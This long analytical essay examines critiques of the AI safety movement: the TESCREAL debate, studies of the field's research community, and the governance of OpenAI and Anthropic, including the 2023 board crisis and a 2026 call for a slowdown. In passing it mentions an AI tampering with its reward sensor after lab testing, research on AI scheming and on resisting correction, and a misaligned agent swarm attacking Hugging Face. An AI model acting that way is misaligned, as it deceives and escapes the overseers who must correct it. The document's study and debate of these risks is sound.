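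### Can anyone test a system for everything?

Gebru and Torres's most useful argument, which doesn't depend on their claims about ancestry, is that an undefined system such as AGI cannot be properly tested for safety. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do. A hospital buying software to transcribe doctors' notes can specify the languages, the accents and the highest acceptable error rate, then test the software against those requirements. Users may ask a general chatbot about a drug dose, a lease or a suicidal friend, and nobody can list in advance everything that needs testing. Very large training sets make the problem worse, because developers are less likely to document or understand what is in them.

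Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that AGI developers don't agree on what they are building either. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. A test based on that definition would measure commercial usefulness, so a dangerous system could pass it.

The argument shows that no set of tests can certify a system as safe for every use, but developers can still usefully check whether a model helps people to make weapons or deceives its operators. They would learn something important from a failure, and less from a pass. Advocates of alignment have a similar worry. Holden Karnofsky, for example, describes a system that behaves well in the laboratory and tampers with its reward sensor afterwards. Both arguments, if correct, are reasons not to build AGI yet. Advocates of alignment mostly hope for better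 methods of testing and control, whereas Gebru and Torres want researchers to build narrower systems with a defined purpose.

People rely on one another for open-ended work without testing each other in every situation, partly because they can hold a person responsible when something goes wrong. Gebru and Torres argue that AI companies use the language of safety to escape this responsibility. A company that claims to be protecting humanity from a future machine can present itself as a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and accumulates power.

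In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru gave examples from OpenAI. One of the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output said that five months of the work had damaged his mental state so badly that he lost his family. OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then suggested it might leave the European Union when regulation arrived there. It also quietly withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text, while people were using such tools to accuse students of cheating.

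These cases show that a company's conduct didn't match its language, but not that the language protected it. Better evidence would be a regulator, court or large customer that treated a company more leniently because of its stated concern for safety. The complaint is plausible even without such a case, and it requires no theory about eugenics, but the evidence supports a charge of hypocrisy more than a claim that companies avoid the law this way.

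### Brennan's reply

The best-known defence of the people labelled TESCREALists is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the seven ideologies as one creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both count as TESCREALists, yet Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

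Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Torres fears that if the goal is a paradise of astronomical value, people will justify almost anything to reach it, and cites Yudkowsky's argument that one person's torture for 50 years would be better than a tiny irritation in the eyes of an unimaginable number of people. Brennan answers that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that effective altruists mostly refuse to follow such arguments to their conclusions, which they call "getting off the crazy train". This fairly describes how most of them behave, but it isn't very reassuring, because Brennan admits that people struggle to explain why they stop where they do.

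One of Torres's examples is a policy proposal rather than a thought experiment. Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries building dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments have made similar calculations since 1945, and that the moratorium on AI research Torres favours would also need enforcing.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. That is true when the expected danger is high. But at the 0.1% chance of catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, the priority given to AI depends on philosophy, because spending on AI risk does more good than spending on bednets only if future lives count.

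Brennan spends much of the essay on Torres's own call to slow or halt technological innovation, and asks what would happen to the premature babies who depend on it. That is a good question for Torres, but it has no bearing on the claims about whether AGI can be tested and who funded DeepMind. Brennan says little about those claims or the charge of eugenic origins.

### What boosters and doomers share

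Gebru and Torres already had an answer to the example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen. They see the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction as "two sides of the same coin". According to Torres, both camps want people to become digital, live for ever and settle space, and they disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want faster AI development, have "more or less identical" visions.

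Brennan concedes much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and equal laws would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The TESCREAL label can therefore help an outsider see what the two camps take for granted.

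The TESCREAL label is much less helpful for predicting what anyone will do. Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the development of AGI, but the label groups Yudkowsky with people who oppose Torres on this, the most urgent practical question. The label is also poor at explaining why people outside the bundle come to share the same fear. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were not part of the bundle, and attributes their change of mind largely to their contacts, Bengio's with Max Tegmark and Hinton's with his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Those contacts may have influenced them, but if every convert from outside counts as evidence of the bundle's reach, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

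Only the claim of common descent needs the acronym, because it treats seven movements as one thing with a shared history. A critic can document the investments and the racist remarks by naming the people responsible. Using the label also implies that others in the bundle share the blame, which is the least supported part. The arguments about testing and accountability apply equally to a company whose founders have never heard of cosmism, and Gebru made her case against effective altruism's influence in 2022 without using the acronym.

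### The term since 2024

Critics of AGI have continued to use the term. Ethan Zuckerman had already used it in January 2024, in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, to explain a debate he otherwise found esoteric. In 2025 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender recommended the paper in *The Myth of AGI*, though their own argument rests on the vagueness of AGI and the political uses of its promise, not on eugenics. Andreessen once listed "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

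In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Religion News Service linked the attack to rising tension between doomers and accelerationists. Torres still considered the two camps closely related. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the term TESCREAL "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging.

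Torres has also written an entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, which was forthcoming in May 2026 and connects the bundle to all the frontier AI companies. Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company", although Dario Amodei says he is not an effective altruist. Amodei's connections might still make him a TESCREAList under the looser of Torres's two definitions, but under the stricter one Torres would have to show what Amodei believes.

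## Studies of AI safety as a research community

Gebru and Torres explain the AI safety movement by its intellectual origins. Other researchers have studied how the field works now, including what its members read, who funds them, whom they write papers with and which evidence they trust. They ask whether a shared moral outlook shapes what its members study and believe, or whether AI safety is just a specialty with its own habits, like most sciences.

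The most direct study of AI safety as a research community is a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

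*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes a project that began in spring 2022. The team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism. They then identified the research, fellowships and institutions that donors were funding, and used the results to describe the field. They took the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's idea of an "epistemic culture", meaning the practices by which a group establishes what it knows and passes it on. People can learn such practices without sharing the beliefs behind them, so the idea can still apply to the growing number of newcomers who, Ahmed accepts, have no tie to effective altruism.

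### Four sites

The team examined four places where, in their view, moral conviction and claims to knowledge support each other.

**Web forums and career advice.** Ahmed describes a student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, looks for people to discuss it with on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, and then finds a job in alignment through 80,000 Hours. The student joins because of the moral argument, and learns on the forums what a good argument about AI looks like. People who doubt the premises have less reason to stay, so agreement on a forum may partly reflect who has left. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, is more selective. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even researchers who work on alignment professionally have to earn "significant trust" from existing members to join.

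Organisations in the field hire forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a given score on a benchmark. If a model reaches the score earlier than predicted, some people conclude that AI is advancing faster than safety work can follow, and that safety research needs more money. This is reasonable as long as they would treat a later result as evidence against those conclusions. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours moved its forecast for AGI to a later date but kept its strategy. The strategy may never have depended on the exact date, or perhaps no plausible date would have changed it.

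Ahmed lists research on unexpected abilities in larger models, on aligning systems with human values, and on protecting them against rare but destructive events. Privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias fall into a catch-all category called "systemic safety". These categories reflect a moral ranking, because harms that people already suffer are grouped in the catch-all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field more broadly, in what they call "The Safety Conception", without such a ranking.

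Because donors consider AI safety urgent, they have offered prize pools of up to $1 million for solving technical challenges. Some contests take place at academic computer science conferences, partly to bring AI safety into the mainstream. The sponsor chooses the problem, and the entries become part of the literature that makes the problem look established. The FTX Future Fund's Worldview Prize was a partial exception because it invited criticism of the sponsor's beliefs.

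Ahmed asks whether the field could become an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest. The phrase adapts "algorithmic monoculture", a term for many companies relying on the same few AI models. Ahmed also asks whether accepting part of the field's account of safety commits someone to a utilitarian approach centred on extinction, but presents both points as questions rather than findings. Ahmed fears, for example, that a 2023 proposal for companies to spend up to 30% of their research budgets on AI safety could make discriminatory hiring software seem less urgent.

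The four mechanisms are plausible, but the method can't show how strong they are. Cancer charities also fund people who think cancer matters, and the results help the charities raise more money. To show that AI safety is unusual, the team needed a comparison, but they chose not to study AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth. They also started with funded projects, so they were likely to find people close to the funders. Most of the field's current staff have joined since the study began in 2022.

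Ahmed also misdescribes what advocates believe, writing that the British government's 2023 safety summit was concerned with dangers hundreds of years away. Many advocates expect very capable AI within years or decades. This urgency probably explains the career advice and the prizes better than concern for the distant future does.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship records to look for a boundary between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact", then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms,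 and 609 contained both.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the share rises to 90.7%.

These figures probably exaggerate the divide. Co-authors are labelled partly by the paper they wrote together, so they will tend to get similar labels. The network also covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had worked with both vocabularies. The paper reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are within their own field. These percentages imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the fields. Links within a field would then be 4.9 out of every 5.9, or 83%, with no links left for a mixed group.

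But someone who has written only safety papers can't have co-written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, so each link between the fields must involve someone who has written both and whom the calculation assigned to one side. Some of the links within each field probably involve such people too.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the figure in the results is for authors.) When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people therefore connect almost any two groups in this network, so the result is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

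The next table gives the share of pairs that a chain of co-authors connects.

| Maximum length of chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. The two groups are still somewhat separate, since 16.9% of the pairs in the last column are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled. But the safety researchers are more tightly connected than the ethics researchers, who are scattered.

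The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a lot of alignment research first appears, so it may miss the most closed part of the field. It also measures collaboration rather than belief, so it can't show whether groups that never work together share the same values or whether close collaborators agree about extinction.

### Safety research outside the movement

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines peer-reviewed research instead of the funding that Ahmed's team traced, and it describes what looks like a different field. In November 2023, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers connected to 11 influential works, and kept 383 in all.

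Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because somebody mislabelled its training data. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included work on whether an AI agent would accept correction and on what happens when an agent can rewrite its own code. They conclude that much AI safety research continues ordinary safety engineering. They warn that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who don't share that concern, mislead the public, and turn people who reject forecasts of existential catastrophe against safety measures in general.

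Each team's sample favours its own conclusion. The review searched for "robust", which favours papers on robustness, and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The other study started from longtermist texts and the projects donors fund, so it was bound to find longtermists. Both can be right, because "AI safety" covers people who joined to prevent extinction and people who have always worked on unreliable software. Anyone describing the moral outlook of "the field" has to specify which group they mean.

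The pair's 2026 comparison of 3,550 papers suggests that safety and ethics researchers can ask different questions about the same subject. When ethics researchers study explanations, they often ask whether people can understand an automated decision and act on what they learn. Safety researchers more often examine a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. Other subjects are studied almost entirely by one group, such as self-improving AI by safety researchers and algorithms that manage workers by ethics researchers. Moral outlook could explain these differences, but so could training, since a computer scientist and a sociologist notice different things.

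Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the titles and abstracts of safety papers have grown more similar to those of ethics papers. If the safety field were closing itself off, they should have grown less similar. But the researchers caution that writing in the two fields may sound more alike because people in both now use the same AI tools to write.

### What researchers think of one another's methods

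Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people from both AI safety and AI ethics. They asked how useful interviews, surveys and experiments with people are compared with methods such as automated benchmarks.

Respondents in every discipline valued research with people more than their current practice reflected. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). They rated a preference for not doing such research at 1.3. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

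Technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines. They also valued human research less than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI systems together with their social setting, but the difference was modest. The estimated preference for human methods was 0.74 among sociotechnical researchers and 0.42 among technical researchers, so technical researchers still preferred human methods, at least for serious risks that already exist.

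The interviews suggest that some of the resistance comes from computer science rather than from effective altruism or any view about the future of humanity. One doctoral student disguised an interest in social questions as ordinary AI research because their adviser cared only about benchmarks and AGI. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

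Respondents also rated four risks, including human extinction. Governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent, but the disciplines largely agreed on how severe they were. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers choose different methods because they disagree about the stakes. People who attend a joint conference are more likely than most to agree. Bo and colleagues also didn't collect detailed information on respondents' political views, so they can't show whether people with different moral outlooks prefer different evidence.

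### Why build outside the universities?

People in the field often say they built their own institutions because universities didn't want the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Universities also lacked the computing power to train leading models.

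This account convincingly explains how the separate institutions began, but it is less persuasive as a reason to keep them apart. Saphra says the subject is now extremely popular with students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

A more current reason for skipping peer review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Machine-learning researchers generally post their work online before review, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do their reviews. Safety researchers who skip peer review may therefore be giving up less than it seems.

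The argument that AI is moving too fast to spend time writing papers is partly circular. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center observes that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write. That belief then gives them a reason to avoid the process in which outsiders could challenge it. This is the clearest example here of conviction affecting how people handle evidence. Non-academic researchers gave Krueger more ordinary reasons in 2023, saying that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.

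Insularity causes problems even when everyone acts in good faith. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Researchers quoted by Transformer compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. They point out that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers that claim to find scheming. The Hugging Face hack shows that the worry about scheming was reasonable, but not that the earlier scheming experiments supported it.

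The field also contains plenty of dissent. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for one popular kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders for it. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work on the method. Transformer published its criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Insiders also reply that many newcomers have no connection with effective altruism. The field's growth makes this likely, though there seems to be no reliable count. Ahmed agrees, but argues that these newcomers still pass through institutions that effective altruists shaped. MATS, for example, depends on a small circle of donors with ties to the movement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. These connections give the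 movement a chance to influence newcomers, but don't show that it changes what they believe.

### Evidence that would settle it

Every specialism has favourite methods, and its members tend to know one another, so a fair test of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics needs a baseline. Researchers could repeat Roytburg and Miller's analysis on two neighbouring fields with no moral quarrel, such as computer vision and language processing. If those fields are just as separate, the divide between safety and ethics looks ordinary.

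Training programmes offer a better test of influence. Researchers could survey all the applicants to a programme like MATS about their values, their forecasts and the problems they want to study, both when they apply and two years later. They could then compare the people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If only the successful applicants became more worried about extinction, the programme probably changed their minds. If both groups did, news about AI is a better explanation. If nearly everyone was already convinced when they applied, the selection happened earlier, perhaps on the forums.

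Neither test would show whether people judge evidence fairly. To test this, researchers could send reviewers the same experiment, telling half that a model deceived its operators and half that it didn't. Specialists should rate the method equally in both versions. Reviewers who rate it higher when the result confirms their fears are protecting a belief. The test should include critics of the field, who may make the opposite mistake. Records of rejected grant applications would also help, because published grants don't include the ideas donors turned down.

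### A code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules that could make the field's claims easier for outsiders to check. The case for special rules is that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers often have to show what it won't do, even under attack. A system that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe.

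The code's eight principles would require researchers, among other things, to register their plans in advance, report failed experiments, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. The duties increase with the stakes. Someone with an early idea would have to do little more than label it as conjecture, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a named committee with at least one outside member would have to record the decision and set a date or condition for reviewing it.

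In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also assessed the papers alone and had no comparison group. Independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too, so the result doesn't show that alignment researchers are unusually closed to outside checks.

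The code would catch errors more reliably than it would catch groupthink, because a second team could count as independent even if it shared the first team's funder, training and moral outlook. The code is also stricter about reassuring claims than alarming ones. A researcher who claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent replication or a hostile test. One who claims to have found scheming in a model might only need to register a plan, report all results and supply the materials for a replication. The stricter rules would apply once somebody used the finding to justify a deployment or a government policy, but by then the finding could already have influenced what the field studies.

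## OpenAI and Anthropic: moral urgency as a reason to build

Some of the people who fear advanced AI most have responded by building it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both took the danger seriously, and the case for building AI anyway has three premises:

1. Someone will build very capable AI whether or not we do.
2. Careful builders are less likely to cause a catastrophe than careless ones.
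3. Safety researchers need the strongest models, which are easiest to study inside the companies that train them.

If these claims are true, it seems to follow that people worried about AGI should be among the first to build it. But a new company also affects its rivals, which may copy its precautions or hurry to stay ahead of it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if one of the existing companies builds AGI first. A careful company joins the race with a 1 in 3 chance of finishing first, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

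| Effect on the race | Risk if the careful company wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Rivals copy some precautions | 10% | 15% | 13.3% |
| Everyone hurries | 12.5% | 25% | 20.8% |
| Both | 12.5% | 18.75% | 16.7% |

The company's own care lowers the overall risk by only about three percentage points. If its arrival makes everyone hurry and this raises every risk by more than a fifth, the world would have been safer without the company.

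### One laboratory to counter another

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a court in May 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI in 2015 because Google seemed so far ahead, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He also said that he and his co-founders didn't want any one person to control AGI.

Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, so he had a reason to stress his own good intentions and Musk's ambition. Altman said Musk initially wanted "total control" of any for-profit arm. He also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to the company if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children.

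Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a non-profit, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). Money from effective altruists followed in 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise was sensible, but it left OpenAI to decide which projects qualified. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which later raised tens of billions of dollars.

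Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei explains that he had long wondered whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how developers trained, tested and guarded their systems, and that a company that did these things well could make the risk from every company's models lower than it would be if that company didn't exist.

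Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the mechanism works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that it also works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead. This qualification makes it harder to justify leading, because a company in second place could get some of the benefit with less of the acceleration.

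Anthropic's leaders deny that effective altruism defines the company. Daniela Amodei, its president, told *Wired* in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said it was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes both remarks and reports on a memo circulating in the White House. The memo's author, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, puts Amodei at the movement's foundation. People can accept the case for building AI without being effective altruists, though donors from the movement helped fund both OpenAI and Anthropic.

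Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, the same year he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Each new founder could truthfully claim that someone else was already building AGI. OpenAI's founders could point to Google, Anthropic's to OpenAI, and Musk to all of them. Earlier founders with the same worries had helped to make that claim true. More recently the rival has often been China. After the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic called for democracies to keep the lead and warned that time was short.

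### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its purpose from commercial pressure by giving control to a non-profit board whose only task was to make sure its AI was "broadly beneficial" to humanity. In November 2023 the president of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, argued that non-profit status made OpenAI more trustworthy than competitors such as Meta. Vinod Khosla, another investor, was less impressed, telling a conference that month that "people get hung up on structure."

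On 17 November four of the six directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Altman. Their stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and they offered little detail. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within a week he was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board.

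Many early accounts blamed effective altruism. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published during the standoff, described three directors' ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the think tank where she was director of strategy. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. D'Angelo's ties were looser. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar concerns about AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

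Testimony at Musk's trial in 2026 supports a different explanation. Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal. Another former director testified that she voted to remove Altman because his pattern of deception had created a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Directors and executives also said he resisted the board's oversight. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had expressed "extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT without telling it.

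The most useful witness was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who was not a director and wanted Altman to stay. She recalls pressing the board for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Yet she described much the same conduct as the directors had, testifying that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

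Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, and Altman mostly replied that he was unaware of the accusations or asked to see the specific testimony. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but we can't tell from the verdict what jurors thought of Altman's honesty. Still, several people with different loyalties gave similar accounts, so the claim that effective altruism alone caused the dismissal looks wrong. Fear of AI may have contributed, since a director who thinks the product could be catastrophic has more reason to care whether the chief executive is truthful about safety reviews.

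Tallinn drew his conclusion within days, before most of this evidence was public. He told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them. The later evidence supports his warning about voluntary schemes better than his emphasis on effective altruism. The board could legally dismiss Altman but couldn't stop the staff from rebuilding the company at Microsoft, and a board with entirely different beliefs would have faced the same problem.

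Anthropic has its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors. Those directors would still depend on employees who can leave and investors who want a return. That pressure has probably grown since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic had also pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

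The change follows from the case for building. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may finish first. But Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Depending on what counts as a significant lead, Anthropic may have promised to pause only in circumstances that rarely occur.

Defenders of the new policy argue that transparency can achieve more than a pause by a single company. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, describes precautions the whole industry would need, and seeks outside review. This could help legislators write rules that bind every company. Until legislators do, outsiders may learn more about a danger without any assurance that Anthropic will pause because of it.

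### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he gave up a good deal of money by leaving.

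Coxon said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. In posts reproduced by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called this an arrogant gamble that shouldn't start in a private company's chat channels. In his view, entering the race should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

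Coxon doubted that the race was inevitable. He thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. Preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted in Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would cut corners as the pressure grew. His posts are therefore good evidence of how people in the companies justify their work, but weaker evidence that Anthropic has behaved badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*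 (2026). Hubinger's admission carries more weight than Coxon's posts because he is senior, works on the problem and was still at the company.

Four days after the resignation, and two months after AI company employees had published an open letter, Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

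1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

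Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair argument that some research needs stronger models. But laws, safety standards and teams of outside evaluators also take time to create, and people could have started on all of them in 2023.

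Amodei now calls existing models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and their needs are a poor reason to train stronger models. Some researchers could also study the best models as embedded evaluators, without working for the companies that build them.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company would also voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the company's measures as experiments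 rather than permanent commitments.

Amodei, too, thinks self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. Tallinn had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier. Meanwhile, the two companies have kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in the month of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

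Some critics object to Amodei's role in deciding the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown could help preserve its lead, especially if rules make it hard for new companies to catch up. However, a delay that applies only to Anthropic requires it to give something up, and is better evidence of good faith than a call for everyone to slow down. Other critics want to ban superintelligence. Amodei rejects a ban and calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

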